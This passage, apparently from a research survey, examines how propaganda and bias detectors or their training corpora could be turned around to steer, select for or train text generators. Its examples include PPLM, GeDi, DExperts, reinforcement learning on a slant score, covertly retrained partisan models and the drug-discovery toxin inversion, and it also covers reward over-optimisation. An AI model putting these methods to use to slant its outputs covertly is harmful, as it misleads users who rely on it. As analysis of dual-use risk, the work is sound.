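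An ordinary detector is badly suited to steering text word by word. Its developers trained it on whole sentences or articles, not on fragments such as "The mayor's scheme". It would also be very slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in *GeDi* that a standard classifier would have to run once for each candidate word or word fragment at every step, and a language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers found four ways around this.

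*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM) uses gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each number inside a model to increase the classifier's score. Before each new word, PPLM slightly adjusts the model's internal record of the preceding text, usually three to ten times, while a penalty keeps the result close to what the unmodified model would have written. Combined with selection, this produced the rise from 19.3% to 73.7% in the table above. The classifier is tiny, but it takes GPT-2's internal numbers as input instead of words, so someone has to train a new one for every generator.

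GeDi replaces the classifier with a small language model that can write in two modes, such as "positive" and "negative". It scores every word in the vocabulary by comparing how likely the word is in each mode, which takes two runs of the small model. This made it more than 30 times as fast as PPLM. When GeDi steered a larger version of GPT-2 towards business news, annotators' average relevance rating rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5.

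Another GeDi experiment shows that steering can transfer a trait without the style of the text it was learned from. The small model had learned sentiment from film reviews. Annotators thought more than half of the positive continuations it wrote for book chapters resembled film reviews, but only 2% did when it guided GPT-2 instead. The figure fell because words typical of any film review were about equally likely in the small model's positive and negative modes, so they cancelled out. A guide trained on slanted American political news might therefore slant text on other subjects too, although Krause and colleagues tried this only with sentiment.

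In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) kept the classifier but trained it on unfinished text. They cut each training example off at every point and taught the classifier to predict whether the complete text would have the desired trait. At each step, their program takes the model's 200 most likely next words and multiplies each word's probability by the classifier's prediction. Annotators judged 78% of the steered passages to be on topic, against 16% of unsteered ones. FUDGE needs only the model's word probabilities, so it can steer a model whose internal workings are secret, as long as the provider reveals those probabilities.

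Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used no classifier at all. They fine-tuned one small language model on text with the trait they wanted, the "expert", and another on text with its opposite, the "anti-expert". The generator's probability for each word then changes according to how the two disagree:

$$\tilde{p}(x_t) \propto p(x_t)\left(\frac{p^{+}(x_t)}{p^{-}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

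where $p^{+}$ comes from the expert, $p^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With toxic comments as the material to avoid, the chance that GPT-2 produced at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts fell from 52% to about 13%.

Their sentiment experiment shows most clearly that such a device is reversible. Starting from neutral openings, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations half the time, according to an automatic sentiment classifier. With $\alpha$ at 3.2 this rose to 94%, and with $\alpha$ at −3.2 it fell to 4%. Both settings used the same two small models. Dathathri and colleagues had already acknowledged that someone could use PPLM's method of removing toxic language to produce it.

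Krause and colleagues concluded that it may be possible to generate text with any attribute that a program can classify accurately. This is the most general form of the inversion claim, but the evidence for it is mostly limited to sentiment, topic and toxicity. These show in individual words, so a program can judge them early and steer towards them in small steps. Loaded language and name-calling are similar. Card-stacking is harder to steer towards because it depends on what the finished article omits, and a classifier reading a half-written article can hardly tell which facts will be missing at the end.

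None of the four methods used a detector as released. In each case, the researchers trained a new component on labelled examples. Liu and colleagues found that about 650 toxic comments were enough to match GeDi at reducing toxicity. These papers therefore show that labelled data can steer a generator, but they are weaker evidence that a published detector's score can.

Ordinary classifiers can also guide text a block at a time, a middle course between selecting whole responses and adjusting each word. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes generating text in blocks, scoring the partial text after each one and continuing from the better candidates. For sentiment, it used a small classifier with 66 million parameters, trained on film reviews. Scoring each block takes far fewer evaluations than scoring every word, and a block is closer to the complete sentences that most detectors were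 trained on. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still divides current methods into those that select whole responses and those that adjust each word. Its formula for adjusting each word is Bayes' rule with an adjustable strength.

For most purposes, however, people no longer need these methods to control a model's tone or topic, because they can give it written instructions. *AxBench* (2025) compared such instructions with methods that alter a model's internal numbers, using two versions of Google's Gemma 2. On average, instructions outperformed all but one of those methods, and that one did much worse than instructions on the larger model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports an internal method, designed to mimic the effect of an instruction, that outperforms instructions on parts of the same test, but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably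 less relevant to the question.

Classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers can also be used to steer what it writes. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes feeding a model pairs of opposing political statements and training simple classifiers to tell the two sides apart from those numbers. Each classifier gives a direction in the numbers, and adding that direction while the model writes shifts its political slant. The aim was to reduce bias, but the same method can shift the slant either way. A detector that reads news articles provides no such direction, because it looks only at the text.

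### Training a generator on the score

Selection and steering don't change the generator, so the person needs the detector for every text. Reinforcement learning uses the detector's score to train the generator. The generator writes many texts, the detector scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Afterwards, the generator writes that way without the detector.

If the trainer only maximised the average score, the model would end up producing the single highest-scoring text it could find, over and over. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

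$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $r(x)$ is the reward for text $x$. The first term is the average reward of the texts $\pi$ writes. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

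Korbak and colleagues show that this objective leads back to Bayes' rule. Define a target model by

$$\pi^{*}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi^{*})$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for AI agents that act in several steps.

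If the reward is the logarithm of the detector score, the exponential undoes the logarithm, and the target becomes the original model's probability multiplied by the score to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, this is the same rule used for the three drafts, so training would aim for 0.33, 0.47 and 0.21. With $\beta = 1/3$, each score is cubed, and the proportions become about 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. With no penalty, the model would write only the heavily slanted draft. A trainer can thus favor high-scoring text as strongly as desired, although a score optimized too far stops measuring what its developers intended.

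Most published political uses of this method aim to reduce slant. The survey *Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes work from 2021 that used a classifier to guide reinforcement learning and lower GPT-2's political bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more capable version. It addresses models that treat comparable subjects differently, for instance by criticising one religion at length and hedging about another.

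Their scoring model was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a written rubric of 38 manipulation techniques. For each topic, they prepared one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference answer. Gemini then rated each new answer from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was highest at 3. Rewarding balance alone would have taught the model being trained to hedge or refuse, so they multiplied the balance reward by a separate helpfulness score.

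They applied this to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with about 500 prompts for political balance and about 500 for helpfulness. GPT-5.5 then scored how evenly the model treated matched left-wing and right-wing topics. Qwen's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, while the best of the leading models in the comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, reached 47.4%.

The experiment is good evidence that someone with modest resources can use a slant score to reshape a model's political writing. The scorer was a language model prompted to return one of five values, which makes it fairly similar in kind to NewsLens and its Manipulation Index. Coarse scores make it harder to choose the best of a few drafts, but training averages over so many drafts that five levels were evidently enough.

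A trainer could move the reward's peak from 3 to 1 or 5, though Phan and colleagues did not try this. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) had already used existing classifiers as a training signal for slanted output. The reference answers at the two ends of the scale came from Gemini under instructions to lean left or right, so the training would push Qwen towards writing that a plain instruction can already produce. Unlike an instruction, however, retraining would make the model lean that way by default, even for users who never asked for it and don't know the model was changed. That is a danger to people who rely on someone else's model. For a propagandist who only wants articles to publish, giving a model an instruction takes less work than retraining it.

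A prompted detector is also slower than a small classifier. If a trainer scored eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the full NewsLens pipeline would need six to ten days at the speeds Bose gives for the free processor. Using only the Propaganda Detector might cut that to between one and two days. A small classifier like those in the studies above would take far less time, so it is the more practical reward for anyone with little money.

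### The drug-discovery precedent

The best-known case of inverting a scoring model comes from chemistry. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment that a small American company ran for a talk at a Swiss government conference on threats to the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them with predictive models. It normally rewards molecules for their expected effect on a disease and penalises them for expected toxicity. For the talk, the company's researchers made it reward toxicity instead.

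The software ran on the company's own server and in less than six hours proposed 40,000 molecules that scored in the range the researchers had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data. Many others were new, and the toxicity model predicted that some of these would be more poisonous than the known agents. The researchers write that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them in decades of work.

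This was a real inversion in the sense of Bayes' rule. A generator supplied plausible candidates, a scoring model built to avoid harm ranked them, and changing the sign of the score reversed the search. The reversal required no new data or unusual computer. The reappearance of known weapons is the most informative result because it suggests that the score led the search to something real, not just to a quirk of the predictive model.

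Urbina and colleagues didn't synthesise any of the molecules or check whether anyone could, and the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. They argue that software and commercial laboratories could help with the remaining steps, but say that producing a dangerous substance would still take some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology.

The mechanism is the same for a bias detector, with drafts in place of molecules and a bias score in place of toxicity. Text is more worrying in one respect, because a generated article can be published immediately, while a generated molecule is only a design that still has to be made.

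The comparison with toxicity models fails because the two scores predict different kinds of things. Toxicity is a physical property that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a laboratory test can check the prediction, and a model that works perfectly finds poisons. A bias score predicts an annotator's judgement, and no step in the procedure measures whether an article changes anyone's mind. Even a perfect bias detector could therefore lead to articles that convince nobody.

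The two cases also differ in what people can already do. Very few people could design a new nerve agent unaided, so software that proposes thousands of candidates might give an attacker an ability they would otherwise lack, but almost anyone can write a slanted article or ask a language model for one.

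## Using a detector's training data to train a generator

Developers often publish the labelled texts used to train a detector, and these texts can be more useful to a propagandist than the detector. A detector outputs a few labels and numbers for each text, whereas the training data contains whole passages sorted by technique. Passages that train a classifier to recognise loaded language can also train a language model to write it.

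A corpus also avoids the detour through Bayes' rule, because the passages that annotators marked as biased are already samples of what the propagandist wants. If there are $N$ of them, $x_1$ to $x_N$, fine-tuning adjusts the generator's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make them as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta}(x_i)$$

The fine-tuned generator then writes similar text by default, and the person never has to run the detector. The corpus will also work with any generator released later. But the generator copies whatever the passages have in common, so it picks up their subjects, period and house style along with the slant.

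### Loaded language from a detection corpus

*Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection* (Huang and McKeown, 2022) is the clearest documented case. Huang and McKeown wanted to improve fake news detection. Detectors trained on machine-written fake news did badly on fake news written by people, so they set out to generate training articles that were closer to the human-written ones. They read about 40 articles that spread false claims on untrustworthy sites. About a third used propaganda techniques, and more than half mixed true and false claims, typically with one or two false claims in an otherwise factual article. Based on this, their generator takes a genuine news article, replaces an important sentence with a false one, and in some articles adds a propaganda technique.

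BART, a language model that can fill gaps in a text, generated the false sentences. When trained only by imitation, it sometimes restated the sentence it was replacing. Huang and McKeown discouraged this with a second, existing model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. The reward was higher the less BART's new sentence followed from the original, and the share of restatements fell from 7.8% to 3.2%. This is reinforcement learning from a score, but the score measured neither propaganda nor falsehood. A new sentence can differ from the original and still be true. About 400 crowd workers checked the sentences against trustworthy news, and only those they judged inaccurate went into the final dataset.

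The loaded-language examples came from a corpus that other researchers had published to train detectors that mark the exact words of each technique. Of its 2,547 loaded-language passages, Huang and McKeown kept the 1,017 in which an adjective or adverb modified a noun or verb. They then trained another copy of BART to supply such a word where one was missing. In one of their examples, "clashes" in Cairo become "deadly clashes". They trained this copy by imitation alone, without the reward. About a thousand passages were enough, probably because BART had already been trained on a large collection of ordinary news. The generator's other technique, appeal to authority, needed no labelled passages, because BART generated supporting statements and attributed them to named people.

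The dataset has 2,256 articles, half of them genuine. Loaded language appears in 30% of the fake articles, or about 340. Crowd workers rated the plausibility of 100 generated articles at an average of 2.25 out of 3, compared with 2.15 for articles by Grover, a news-writing model from *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). The gap is small, and the comparison favours the newer generator because most of the text in its articles is real journalism, whereas Grover wrote entire articles. Where workers found an article highly plausible, 29.2% said the propaganda had strongly affected their rating. Nobody measured whether the articles changed readers' opinions.

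Huang and McKeown then trained detectors on the generated articles and tested them on human-written articles from two fact-checking sites. They used RoBERTa and a version of Grover adapted for detection. The results below are AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false article above a random true one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training articles | PolitiFact, RoBERTa | PolitiFact, Grover | Snopes, RoBERTa | Snopes, Grover |
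|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier generator | 57.7% | 52.8% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| False sentences only | 61.8% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 50.9% |
| With both techniques | 65.3% | 60.4% | 53.0% | 54.1% |

The full method beats the best earlier one by 3.62 to 7.69 points, which the paper's abstract labels as F1 but its results label as AUC. Even the improved detectors perform poorly, and scores varied by several points between training runs. The propaganda techniques account for most of the gain with Grover but less than half of it with RoBERTa, where the false sentences contributed more. This is modest evidence that the artificial techniques resemble human ones closely enough for a detector to learn from them.

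The study demonstrates inversion, but only narrowly. Huang and McKeown used a corpus published for detection to train a model in one propaganda technique, inserting an emotive word into an existing sentence. They say their method can't produce techniques such as the straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's argument. They withheld the generator but released the articles it had written.

### Grover and its own output

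Zellers and colleagues had worked in the opposite direction, starting with a generator and going on to a detector. They trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of general news from up to 5,000 sites. The articles came with details such as the outlet, date, author and headline, but no propaganda labels, and Grover learned to write articles to match such details. Training the largest version took two weeks and cost about $25,000.

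Grover, which had learned the style of professional journalism, could evidently make propaganda look more respectable without any corpus of labelled techniques. Raters gave 100 articles from propaganda sites an average trust score of 2.19 out of 3, and gave 2.42 to 100 articles that Grover wrote from the same kind of details. Grover's versions of ordinary news scored lower than the human originals. Raters were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a question about style.

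Grover's detector identifies machine-written text, not slant. After training on 5,000 articles generated by Grover, it distinguished such articles from human news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and they argued for releasing it on that basis. But the detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest other detectors. A Grover detector of the same size as those scored 79.5%, against 70.1% for GPT-2, so about half of the original gap came from size.

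Later work mostly weakened the claim. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) found that RoBERTa could identify text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently outperformed GPT-2 models of equal size at the task. RoBERTa generates text poorly, so developers could share a detector like this without also releasing a capable generator. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*, a 2020 survey by Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, adds that Grover's detector did poorly on text from other generators.

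*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea with 15 generators and 23 detecting models. The method needs no training examples. It checks whether small changes of wording make a text less probable according to the detecting model, which is more often true of machine-written text. Generators were usually the best detectors of their own text, but a model with 125 million parameters came within 7 AUC points of them on average, and some partly trained models came within 5. On text from ChatGPT, that small model had an AUC of 81%, compared with 58% for a model from the same family more than 50 times its size.

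Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that a detector trained on a medium-sized model's output also worked on the larger version of that model, although no detector worked on every generator. A defender therefore benefits from samples of similar text but doesn't need the generator that wrote it. Even a perfect detector of machine-generated text would not flag a slanted article by a human reporter, but would flag a neutral one by a machine.

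### Sentence pairs that run both ways

Some bias corpora pair slanted sentences with neutral versions. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected about 180,000 such pairs from Wikipedia edits in which the editor cited the site's neutral point of view rule. In one pair, an editor changed the description of a game's features from "pilfered from" another game to "based on" it. *Towards Detection of Subjective Bias using Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2020) used the same pairs to train detectors, so one corpus has already been used both to detect bias and to rewrite it.

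One of the two rewriting systems that Pryzant and colleagues built has a detector inside it. The detector gives each word $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being biased, and the system uses this to adjust the numbers, $h_i$, that represent the word for the part that writes the new sentence:

$$h_i' = h_i + p_i v$$

Here $v$ is a learned signal that means "change this word". The signal is strong when $p_i$ is high, and a word with $p_i$ near zero usually passes through unchanged. A user can also override the detector and choose which words to change. On a scale from −2 to 2, raters who didn't know which sentence was the original found the rewritten ones less biased by 0.47 points, compared with 0.55 for the Wikipedia editors' own versions.

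Pryzant and colleagues trained only towards neutrality. So did *Multimodal Political Bias Identification and Neutralization* (Bernard, Pleimling and colleagues, 2025), a small project that applied the Wikipedia pairs to political news with weak results. In one sentence about someone leaving the armed forces, its system replaced "discharged" with "graduate". No published experiment seems to train on the pairs in reverse.

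Reversing the pairs would be simple, with the neutral sentence as the input and the biased one as the target. But adding bias is harder to learn from these pairs than removing it. A program that always deleted the most suspicious word matched the Wikipedia editor's change exactly 38% of the time. Adding bias has no such shortcut, because a neutral sentence can be slanted in many ways. The pairs also don't record which side the bias favored, so a reversed model would learn to sound more opinionated, with no control over which opinion it expressed. Some of what it learned would be useless to a propagandist, since about 12% of the edits corrected presuppositions about gender or other groups, such as by changing "mankind" to "humanity".

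The loaded-language model in *Faking Fake News* is probably the closest thing to a reversed neutraliser. Huang and McKeown trained it to add emotive words to sentences, using loaded passages to show which words belonged there. This worked for adding a single adjective or adverb, and Pryzant and colleagues' systems also learned edits of that size.

A neutraliser may be of some use to a propagandist who wants slanted text to pass as neutral, even when it runs in the intended direction. In the headline "John McCain exposed as an unprincipled politician", Pryzant and colleagues' system changes "exposed as" to "described as". The new version no longer presents the accusation as fact, but it still repeats the accusation, in wording that a bias detector is less likely to flag.

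*Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines* (Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) describes a program trained on pairs of left-wing and right-wing headlines, instead of biased and neutral ones, to flip the slant in either direction. The team collected 2,196 pairs of headlines about the same events from AllSides, a site that rates American outlets by political leaning. The program condenses a headline into numbers meant to capture its meaning, then uses those numbers to write a new headline with the opposite slant. Other methods that learned from the headline pairs alone produced strings such as "the the the", so the team also trained the program on sentences from the articles.

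Editing experts understood 73 of the 200 headlines the generator wrote, and judged that 83 of the 200 kept to the event and reversed the slant. The training data partly explains these low scores. When the experts reviewed 100 real pairs of headlines from opposing outlets, they found only 57 that covered the same event with opposite slants. Opposing outlets often write similar headlines, but labels based on the outlet mark them as having opposite slants.

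One headline that the experts accepted as a flip also changed what John McCain did. The original said he urged Republicans not to block a debate on gun control, and the new one said he "has elected to avoid gun control". Chen and colleagues point out that much slant comes from which facts a writer chooses, and that a program can't supply the other side's facts if it has only one article to work from. Their simple classifier correctly classified 89% of whole articles as left or right once they had reduced the effect of a few dominant outlets, but only 59% of single sentences. Corpora of labelled sentences therefore leave out much of what makes an article partisan.

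### Writers trained to lean left or right

A generator can also be trained on whole articles, which a detector can label by the thousand when no annotated corpus exists. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Viable Threat on News Reading* (2020), using 139,668 articles from 15 American outlets. A RoBERTa-based bias detector, which a news site gave them on request, rated each article from −42 (left) to +42 (right). They then fine-tuned one small copy of GPT-2 on the left-leaning articles and another on the right-leaning ones. Keeping a corpus private therefore offers little protection if people can run the detector freely, because they can use it to label new training data.

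Twenty-four readers noticed a bias in the generated articles 92% of the time but gave it the correct rating only 63% of the time. The labels help explain the gap, because every article had to count as left or right, even if its rating was close to zero. One supposedly right-leaning sample scored 5 out of 42 and largely repeated the article it started from, with some invented details. Gupta and colleagues also used the same detector to label the training data and to check the results, so the check would have missed the detector's labeling mistakes.

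Fine-tuning can make a model express more specific views than left or right. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes how researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on four collections of extremist writing. Judging by characteristic words and topics, the resulting models' output was fairly consistent with the source ideologies. The researchers gathered the collections themselves and did not need a detector, so a propagandist could use the same method with a folder of sympathetic articles.

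*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) follows the same pattern with better training methods. It aims to let a news company choose how partisan its articles are, and uses 5,656 news events for which AllSides lists left, centre and right coverage. To build a left-leaning writer, it first trains a model to imitate the left-wing coverage, then applies direct preference optimisation, which *When Agents Persuade* used to steer a model away from propaganda. The same events also supply the data needed to train a right-leaning writer.

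*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) uses labelled text to locate what a language model has already learned about partisan writing, rather than to teach it. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a single direction in the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B that separated Republicans from Democrats with an AUC of 94.5%. Strengthening or removing that direction while the model wrote systematically shifted its output.

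### Old corpora and current models

That result makes it unclear whether generators still benefit from these corpora. Early systems used GPT-2 and BART, which couldn't follow a request for a slanted article, so labelled examples were the only practical way to get one. A current model has been trained on vast amounts of partisan writing and can follow a one-sentence instruction.

General-purpose models are already taking over the tasks of neutralising and recognising bias, for which researchers built the corpora. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini, given a few examples, to rewrite polarising opinion headlines from the left-leaning outlet MSNBC. Pryzant and colleagues had trained a dedicated system for this kind of rewriting on tens of thousands of pairs. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) reports that four general-purpose models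 from different companies agreed with human labels of partisanship about as well as GPT-4o did. Neither study tested models on writing propaganda.

*When Agents Persuade* provides the best evidence on the writing itself. In its baseline, all three models already used more loaded language than human propagandists, so training a model on 1,017 passages to insert one emotive adjective adds nothing to their ability to use it.

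Fine-tuning still has some advantages over simply asking a model to write propaganda. It can give the model a hidden lean, and it may help in languages that general models write less well, in which case the Arabic half of a collection like *ProBel* would be more valuable to a propagandist than the English half. It could also help someone who could only get models that refuse such requests, though in 2026 several downloadable models comply with most requests.

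None of these studies compared a fine-tuned general model with the original model answering a plain request, so it is still unclear whether training on a propaganda corpus improves a current model's articles. If a detector flagged more of the fine-tuned model's articles, that would show only that fine-tuning had made the propaganda easier to recognise.

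## What a detector's score measures and what happens when it is maximised

A detector's score predicts how annotators would label a text, but annotators disagree about propaganda more than detectors' accuracy figures would lead readers to expect. The resulting errors matter more when someone writes a text to get the highest possible score.

### How far annotators agree

Much of the research on propaganda detection uses the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, which also supplied Huang and McKeown's loaded-language passages. To build it, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*) collected 451 articles, most of them from outlets that a rating site classes as propagandistic, and hired professionals to mark every passage that used one of 18 techniques. Crowd workers were unsuitable because, in preliminary experiments, people tended not to recognise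 even clear propaganda if they agreed with it.

Two annotators read each article independently, then met with a third person, the consolidator, to agree on a final version. The team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce.

| Comparison | Passages only | Passages and techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators working alone, first team | 0.30 | 0.24 |
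| Two annotators working alone, second team | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Each annotator against the final version, first team | 0.58 and 0.74 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Each annotator against the final version, second team | 0.76 and 0.42 | 0.74 and 0.39 |

The figures after consolidation are higher partly because they compare each annotator with a consolidated version that the same annotator helped to write, rather than with another annotator. They average about 0.6, and later papers, such as *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026), sometimes quote this average as agreement between annotators.

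Annotators disagreed mostly because one of them had overlooked a passage, and seldom because they had given it different labels. In the first round, 11,122 passages were marked by only one annotator, and 5,921 of those were kept after discussion. The finished corpus has 7,485 passages, so one of the two professional annotators seems to have missed about four in five of them. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence that a text is clean. Jose and Greenstadt wonder whether some of the apparent false alarms that language models raise on this corpus are techniques the annotators missed.

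Sentence labels aren't much more consistent. For BABE, the collection of 3,700 sentences behind Chen and colleagues' detectors, agreement between the five annotators was 0.40 on a similar scale. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* reports a higher figure, 0.63, for *INDI-PROP*, a recent corpus of Indian news. But that figure measures how much marked passages overlap, without correcting for chance, and it comes from only 46 passages in 20 articles. The team deliberately included hard cases, though, which would lower the figure.

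It is also unclear what people mean when they call something propaganda. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), annotators labelled articles from the regular and alternative press. They used "Propaganda" most often alongside "Fake News", "Pejorative" and "Exaggeration", and rarely applied it to the regular press. A detector trained on such labels would learn to recognise text that looks false, insulting or overblown.

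### Why accuracy depends on the size of the passage

The same network can score respectably or poorly depending on what it has to find. On the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues' best F1 scores were 0.61 for deciding whether a sentence contains any propaganda technique, 0.39 for finding the passages that use one, and 0.23 for finding those passages and naming the technique.

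Suppose annotators marked "reckless scheme" and "bleed honest families dry" as loaded language in the invented sentence about the mayor. A detector that marks only "reckless" gets full credit at the sentence level, because it correctly flags the sentence. At the passage level, its precision is 1 because everything it marked was right. Its recall is (8/15 + 0)/2, or 0.27, because it covered 8 of the 15 characters in one passage and none of the other. The resulting F1 is 0.42. If it labelled "reckless" as name-calling instead of loaded language, it would score zero on the full task but still get full credit at the sentence level.

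The baseline scores differ too. About 24% of the test sentences contain a technique, so a program that flags every sentence gets an F1 of 0.39, while a program that marks passages at random scores almost zero. Classifying whole articles is easier still, and Jose and colleagues' F1 of 0.98 may be partly due to their data sources, since 96% of the non-propaganda articles came from one collection and 72% of the propaganda articles came from another.

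*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that used an extended version of the corpus and 14 categories of technique. Forty-four teams submitted results. The best system at finding passages had an F1 of 0.52 and a recall of 47%. When the organisers supplied the passage and asked only for the technique, the best system had an F1 of 0.62. It scored 0.77 on loaded language and 0.74 on name-calling, but 0.08 on the rare category that includes the bandwagon appeal.

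Larger models have not done much better. Creanga and colleagues gave models whole articles from the competition and asked which of the 14 techniques appeared anywhere in them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no training on the task, had an F1 of 0.636. DeBERTa, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned, had 0.632. Nearly half of the techniques Gemini listed were ones the annotators had not marked. When GPT-4.1 had to explain its answers, it found 95% of the techniques, but only 37% of those it listed were right.

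| What the detector has to do | System | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spot a sentence containing any technique | Network from 2019 | 0.61 |
| Find the passages | Network from 2019 | 0.39 |
| Find the passages and name the techniques | Network from 2019 | 0.23 |
| Find the passages | Competition winner, 2020 | 0.52 |
| Name the technique in a given passage | Competition winner, 2020 | 0.62 |
| List the techniques in an article | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 |

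Creanga and colleagues present their result as a new record for the competition's task, but that task involved single passages. Even without that difference, the gain would be small, because Sprenkamp, Jones and Zavolokina had already cited a score of 0.634 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa, against 0.581 for GPT-4, in *Large Language Models for Propaganda Detection* (2023).

In Jose and Greenstadt's comparison, GPT-4 scored 0.16 on six techniques and a trained RoBERTa system scored 0.67. The 0.67 almost certainly comes from the easier task of naming techniques in passages that the organisers had supplied, because no system in the competition's final test scored above 0.52 at just finding passages. The fairer comparison is with the 2019 network, which had to find the passages itself and scored 0.14 on the same six techniques.

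Fine-tuning makes a clearer difference to small models. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026), RoBERTa's F1 on the BABE sentences rose from 0.63 to 0.85 when it was trained on them. Chen and colleagues' best version reached 0.863. These scores are higher than the agreement between annotators might suggest, partly because each label is a majority vote, which is steadier than one person's opinion. Small differences between papers mean little here, since one older system scored 0.814 in its developers' test and 0.836 in someone else's.

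The models in these comparisons are not the newest, and a current one may do better. But if annotators missed as many techniques as the corpus figures suggest, a model that found every technique would be penalised for finding the ones they missed, so part of the limit on scores comes from the labels.

Raising such a score will mostly mean adding emotive words and insults, rather than using other propaganda techniques. Loaded language and name-calling make up half of the marked passages in the 2019 corpus, and detectors recognise them best.

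### What happens when someone maximises an imperfect score

A detector that is right about most ordinary articles can still be wrong about the few that score highest, because selecting for a high score also selects for articles the detector overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

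The 2020 competition accidentally provided a small example of what can happen when a score is maximised. Teams could test their systems on a development set as often as they liked and see the score each time, but they got no feedback on the final test. The team that was best at finding passages in the development set scored 0.53 there, but only 0.36 in the final test, where it finished 25th. The runner-up dropped to 18th. The organisers suspected that both teams had fitted their systems too closely to the development set.

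Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect under controlled conditions. Checking the true goal at every step with human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its judgements of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then used each proxy either to pick the best of $n$ answers or to train a generator by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

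The proxy's score kept going up. The gold score went up with it for a while, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance from the original generator. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how useful the proxy is at the start, and $\beta$ how quickly its errors come to dominate. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance it returns to zero, so selection has produced no net gain. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

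For best-of-n, the distance depends only on the number of drafts:

$$d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The distance is about 1.25 when picking from 12 drafts, 2.4 from 1,000, and 3.2 from 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. A person choosing among a dozen chatbot drafts is therefore optimising fairly lightly, and may never reach the decline unless the detector is poor. Reinforcement learning usually moves a generator much further.

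Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Chen and colleagues trained their bias detectors on slightly fewer examples, 1,933 sentences, but the threshold may not apply to them because labelling a sentence is simpler than judging answers to all kinds of requests. Penalising the model for drifting from its original version protected against over-optimisation no better than stopping training early.

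Random error can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. When the proxy rises by one point, the true reward rises on average by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

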